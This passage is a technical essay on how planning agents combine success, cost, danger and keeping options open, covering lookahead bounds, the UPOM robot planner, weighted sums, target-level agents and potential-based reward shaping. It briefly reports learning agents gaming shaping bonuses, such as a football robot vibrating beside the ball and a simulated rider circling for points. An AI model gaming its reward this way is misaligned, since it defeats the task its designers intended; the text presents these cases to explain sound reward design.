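An operator who looks only at the chance of success takes the direct route. If she wants the best chance of success with at most a 1% chance of a wreck, she takes the middle route. If she scores all four considerations in points and adds them up, she takes the slow route, but she would take the middle route if she left out the points for the options each route leaves open.

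### Looking a few steps ahead

If the operator can calculate everything, the Bellman equation gives the right total. Otherwise, she can calculate the first h steps exactly and estimate what the position after them is worth:

value of a plan = expected return over h steps + γ^h · (estimated worth of the position after h steps)

Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. The agent might overrate one action by γ^h · ε and underrate another by the same amount, so its first action is at most 2γ^h · ε worse than the best one. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 20, this limit is 38 points when the agent looks one step ahead, 24 when it looks ten ahead and 3 when it looks fifty ahead. Without discounting, the limit doesn't shrink, and looking further ahead helps only if the later positions are easier to judge.

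The estimate only has to get the differences between positions right, because an error that is the same for every position cancels when the agent compares plans. An estimate that leaves out versatility gets those differences wrong.

### A robot planner that scores efficiency and robustness

*Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (Patra, Mason and colleagues, 2020) describes a working system that looks ahead in this way. Its acting program, RAE, carries out a robot's tasks by choosing among methods, which are short programs that may contain further tasks. Before RAE chooses, a planner called UPOM simulates the available methods many times and recommends the one with the best average score.

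The designer can score a method by its *efficiency* or its *success ratio*. Efficiency is 1 divided by the total cost if the method succeeds, and 0 if it fails. Two successful actions with costs c₁ and c₂ therefore have a combined efficiency of 1/(c₁ + c₂). The success ratio, which measures robustness, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its average is the chance of success.

The two scores can rank methods differently. A method that always succeeds at a cost of 10 has an efficiency of 0.1. One that succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 5 has a lower success ratio but a higher efficiency, 0.6/5 = 0.12.

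Efficiency combines cost and success into one number, but a failure scores 0 whether it costs 1 or 1,000, so losing the robot scores the same as giving up at once. Unpredictable costs also raise the average score, even when the average cost is the same. A method that costs either 2 or 18, with equal probability, has an average efficiency of 0.28, nearly three times that of a method that always costs 10.

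UPOM partly accounts for versatility, because it looks for the best method for each later task given how the earlier actions turned out in the simulation. But it gives no value to the state the robot ends up in. If two methods have the same cost and chance of success, they get the same score even if one leaves the robot with a flat battery. Patra and colleagues left out rewards for states to keep the presentation simple, and say that a designer could combine them with costs.

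The simulations also omit external events, such as a change in the weather, and don't include trying a second method after the first fails, although RAE does try another in practice. UPOM's scores therefore don't account for fallbacks like the monkey's second box.

Patra and colleagues tested the system in five simulated settings, including search and rescue and a warehouse. Planning for either efficiency or success ratio improved both, compared with acting without a planner. Five simulations per choice were enough for a clear gain in efficiency, while the success ratio kept rising up to 250 simulations. The success ratio improved more in settings with dead ends, where one bad choice can make failure permanent.

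They also cut the simulations short and estimated the rest. One estimate treated the remaining work as free, another used a hand-written formula, and the third came from a neural network trained on UPOM's earlier results. In four of the five settings, the network beat the other two at one or more depths. With the network, 50 short simulations took about 88% less computing time than 1,000 full ones and still usually beat acting without a planner. The tests support looking ahead with a learned estimate, but they don't show that 1/cost is the right thing to maximise.

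### Weights, limits and lists

The totals in the drone table are a *weighted sum*:

score = 100 × success − cost − 400 × danger + later options

where success and danger are probabilities. A weighted sum is easy to calculate and explain, but it assumes that the exchange rates never change. A unit of fuel, for example, has the same price whether the tank is full or nearly empty.

A weighted sum can also never select certain compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always totals 4 and at least one of the others totals 5 or more, so the third is never chosen. Yet an operator who needs some speed and some safety would choose it.

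Designers of computer games often score each consideration from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores, so that a zero on any of them rules the action out. Multiplying penalises actions that are scored on more considerations. For example, four scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.66, which is lower than a single score of 0.7.

An agent can also set limits on some considerations and optimise the rest, as the operator did when she accepted at most a 1% chance of a wreck. Limits suit requirements that come from outside, such as a law or the size of a fuel tank. They work less well for versatility. If the expedition always had to keep at least two sites within reach, it would have to go to the junction even when it was certain to go to site 1, and would lose 15 points. Several limits together may also rule out every action, so the agent needs to know which one to relax first.

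An agent can also keep the considerations separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, describes learning agents whose reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective. Such an agent can discard any action that is no better than another on any objective and worse on at least one. It can discard the roundabout route because the slow route is better on all four considerations.

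This elimination needs no weights, but somebody still has to choose among the three routes that are left. The more considerations there are, the fewer actions drop out. If two actions have unrelated scores on two considerations, one beats the other on both half the time. With four considerations, one beats the other on all four only one time in eight.

### Aiming at a set level

Some AI safety researchers worry that a capable system will take extreme actions if it maximises any score. They propose giving it a target for its average result instead. This target differs from a minimum, which the system could meet by maximising.

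The agent first works out the lowest and highest average result it could achieve from each position and after each action. It then picks actions that keep the target between these limits and adjusts the target as it goes.

For example, suppose a household robot going out to buy apples can take a bus that reaches the market before closing time on two days out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so by bus it can bring home between 2 and 4 apples on average. Suppose its target is 2.5, which is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying three apples with probability 0.75 and six otherwise. Over all trips, it brings home 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples on average.

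The method meets any target between the limits, provided the agent's model of the world is correct. Often several actions would meet the target, so the agent can choose among them by their danger, their cost or the options they leave open. The target replaces only the goal, and the agent still needs a way to weigh the other three considerations.

A target for the average also doesn't prevent extreme results. The researchers point out that a system with a target for the earth's temperature could meet it on average by randomising between an ice age and runaway warming. They try to avoid this by having the system choose intermediate actions at each step, and they plan to add separate safety criteria.

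### What a versatility term must look like

In the drone table, the value of later options was given. The expedition's choice of camp shows how to calculate it. The specialised camp scores 90 for today's needs and the junction scores 75. But if site 1 is no longer the right site when the expedition sets out, only the junction keeps its value, provided the expedition learns where to go.

To correct the comparison, the expedition can leave the specialised camp at 90 and give the junction a credit of

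90 × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that site 1 is still the right one. With the same 10% chance of a reshuffle in each period as before, the credit grows as follows. The last two columns show what the expedition loses if it uses a fixed bonus instead.

| Periods ahead | Correct credit | Better camp | Loss with a fixed bonus of 10 | Loss with a fixed bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Specialised | 0 | 15 |
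| 1 | 6.0 | Specialised | 0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 | Specialised | 0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 16.3 | Junction | 1.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 24.6 | Junction | 9.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 39.1 | Junction | 24.1 | 0 |

The junction is chosen only if its credit is more than 15. A fixed bonus either exceeds 15 or doesn't, so using one leads to the same choice of camp at every distance, which is wrong at some distances.

The right credit also depends on what the agent has already counted. Suppose it has allowed for the chance that site 1 is wrong but has ignored sites 2 and 3. It then values the specialised camp at 90p and the junction at 80p − 5. The 90 points that the specialised camp might lose are already in the calculation, so the credit should cover only what the extra sites add:

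L × (1 − p) × 80

This is the chance of learning where to go, times the chance that the need has moved, times the value of being able to go there. At t = 5, it is 21.8 if the expedition is sure to learn where to go and 0 if it never will.

An agent that has calculated everything should add no credit. At t = 2, the exact values are 78.6 for the specialised camp and 75 for the junction. Adding the credit of 11.4 would raise the junction's value to 86.4, and the expedition would choose the wrong camp.

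### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Many agents learn from rewards instead of calculating values in advance. When rewards are rare, designers often add bonuses to guide the agent, a practice called *reward shaping*. But a bonus for keeping options open can teach the agent never to use any of them.

Suppose the expedition is at the junction and already knows where to go. Setting out now is worth 80 points on average. The rescue can wait, but each day's delay multiplies its value by 0.95. A designer adds 5 points for every day spent at the junction, for the paths it keeps open. Waiting one more day is then worth 5 + 0.95 × 80 = 81 points, so the expedition waits. The calculation is the same every day, so the expedition never leaves.

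Learning agents have behaved in this way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a simple version of a similar problem with a simulated bicycle. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, with no extra penalty for steps back, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point. The rider can then collect more points by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

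Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each position s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the bonus when it enters a position with a high potential and loses it when it leaves. If the junction has a potential of 20 and every other position has 0, setting out now is worth 80 − 20 = 60. Waiting a day deducts (1 − 0.95) × 20 = 1 point, so waiting and then setting out is worth −1 + 0.95 × 60 = 56. Setting out now is better by 4 points, the same margin as without the bonus.

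The reason is that almost all the potentials cancel. Over h steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^h · Φ(last position) − Φ(first position)

The potential of the first position, Φ(s), is the same whatever the agent does next. The other term shrinks to zero as h grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every action from s then loses Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other form of bonus preserves the best action in every decision problem.

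If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the last term doesn't shrink to zero. An expedition that ended after ten days would keep 0.95¹⁰ × 20 ≈ 12 points for finishing at the junction. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues describe the standard remedy of setting the potential to zero at the end. This is right if the final position no longer matters. If the expedition will go on to other rescues, its final position has value, and the designer should include that value in the task itself.

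By the same formula, if an agent plans only h steps ahead and adds up the shaped rewards, the last position contributes γ^h · Φ, which is the same as using the potential Φ to estimate that position's value. The potential can therefore change which action such an agent chooses, and it should be as close as possible to the true continuation value. According to Klassen's slides, learning becomes easy if the potential equals the continuation value. The best action then has an average shaped reward of 0 at every step and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead.

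A versatility score that depends only on the position can serve as Φ. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues extend the guarantee to more complicated bonuses, such as those that change as the agent explores, but only if the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. They say this condition excludes most bonuses based on empowerment.

A bonus that keeps the best policy unchanged may still do little to help the agent find it. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several such bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are extremely rare. None did better than an ordinary exploration bonus without that guarantee. Their own method, which corrects the bonus only when it would change which action the agent prefers, did better than the ordinary bonus. However, the agent has to estimate which action it would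 prefer without the bonus, and those estimates may be poor early in training.

### When the considerations affect one another

A weighted sum treats the four considerations as separate, but having more options later can change how much risk is worth taking now. *Investment Flexibility and the Acceptance of Risk* (Gollier, Lindsey and Zeckhauser, 1997) compares an investor who must fix both of her investments at the start with one who can choose the second after seeing how the first turned out. It shows that whether the flexible investor takes more risk depends on the choices available.

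If the first choice is between a safe project and a risky one, the flexible investor takes the risky project whenever the rigid investor would. Flexibility can only make the risky project more attractive, because she can use what she learns from it in her second choice. It adds nothing to the safe project, since she learns nothing from it.

If both first projects are risky, the result can be reversed. Gollier and colleagues give an example in which an investor has 1 unit of wealth and judges outcomes by the logarithm of her final wealth. One project leaves her with 1 or 3, with equal probability. A riskier version replaces the 3 with either 4.5 or 2. She would be indifferent between the two if there were no second period. In the second period, she can take a gamble that gains 2 or loses 1, which is worthwhile only if she has more than 2.

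The rigid investor refuses the second gamble, because she might have only 1 left and lose everything. A tiny improvement in the riskier version is then enough to make her choose it. The flexible investor can take the gamble only if the first project goes well. With this flexibility, the safer version is as good for her as a certain 3.16 and the riskier version as a certain 3.09, so she prefers the safer one. The later gamble makes her less willing to take an extra risk now.

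Gollier and colleagues also consider an investor who can put any amount into one risky asset. If her relative risk aversion is constant and no higher than 1, being able to adjust the amount later never reduces what she invests at first. For any constant value above 1, it reduces her initial investment for some assets. In one example, an investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 puts 17.07% of her wealth into the asset if she must fix the amount in advance, and 16.78% if she can adjust it.

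Extra options also make a fatal accident worse, because the agent loses them all. An agent that adds a versatility credit may therefore need a larger penalty for danger.

Cost and versatility can also overlap, since using a resource often reduces what the agent can do later. Suppose a drone has 10 units of charge. A fast route uses 4 and a slow route uses 2. There is a 40% chance of another call before the drone can recharge, and answering that call would be worth 50 points and need 8 units. The fast route leaves only 6 units, too few to answer the call, which loses 0.4 × 50 = 20 points on average.

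If electricity costs 1 point per unit, the fast route costs 2 more points for electricity and 20 more in lost opportunity, and the operator should count both. But if she had priced each unit of charge at 10 points because charge is scarce, the 2 extra units would cost 20 points, which already covers the missed call. Subtracting another 20 for lost versatility would count the missed call twice.

### A procedure, with checks for double counting

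An agent that can't calculate everything can combine the four considerations as follows.

1. Put the value of the goal, the ordinary costs and the serious losses in one unit. If nobody is willing to put a number on a particular loss, set a limit on its probability.
2. Describe each position fully enough to show what the agent can do next, including its fuel, money, equipment and knowledge.
3. Discard actions that break a limit, and actions that are worse than another on some counts and better on none.
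4. Look ahead at least as far as the next choice that new information could change. For the expedition, this is the day it sets out.
5. If that is too far, estimate what the last position is worth. Give credit for an extra option only in proportion to the chance that the agent will learn it is the best one, and the margin by which it would then be better.
6. Take the first action of the best plan, and repeat the calculation when news arrives.
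7. Vary the least certain numbers. If a small change reverses the choice, better information about that number may be worth paying for.

Several quick tests can show whether the agent has counted something twice:

- **Remove the uncertainty.** If the agent knows exactly what it will need, the credit for other options should fall to zero, as it does for the junction at t = 0.
- **Delete the extra options.** Leave out the versatility credit, remove the options from the model and recalculate. If the total falls, the model already includes at least part of their value.
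- **Extend the lookahead.** Once the calculation includes a later choice in full, the separate credit for that choice should disappear.
- **Go round in a circle.** Without discounting, the bonuses for a trip that ends where it began should add up to zero. If they add up to more, the agent may learn to repeat the trip for ever.
- **Add a duplicate.** A second copy of an option should add nothing unless it might be available when the first is not.
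- **Follow one unit of fuel and one accident through the sum.** The expedition's charge for danger assumed that an accident would leave it 300 points worse off, which includes the rescues it could no longer carry out. If the model also moves the expedition to a position with a lower continuation value after an accident, it counts those lost rescues twice.
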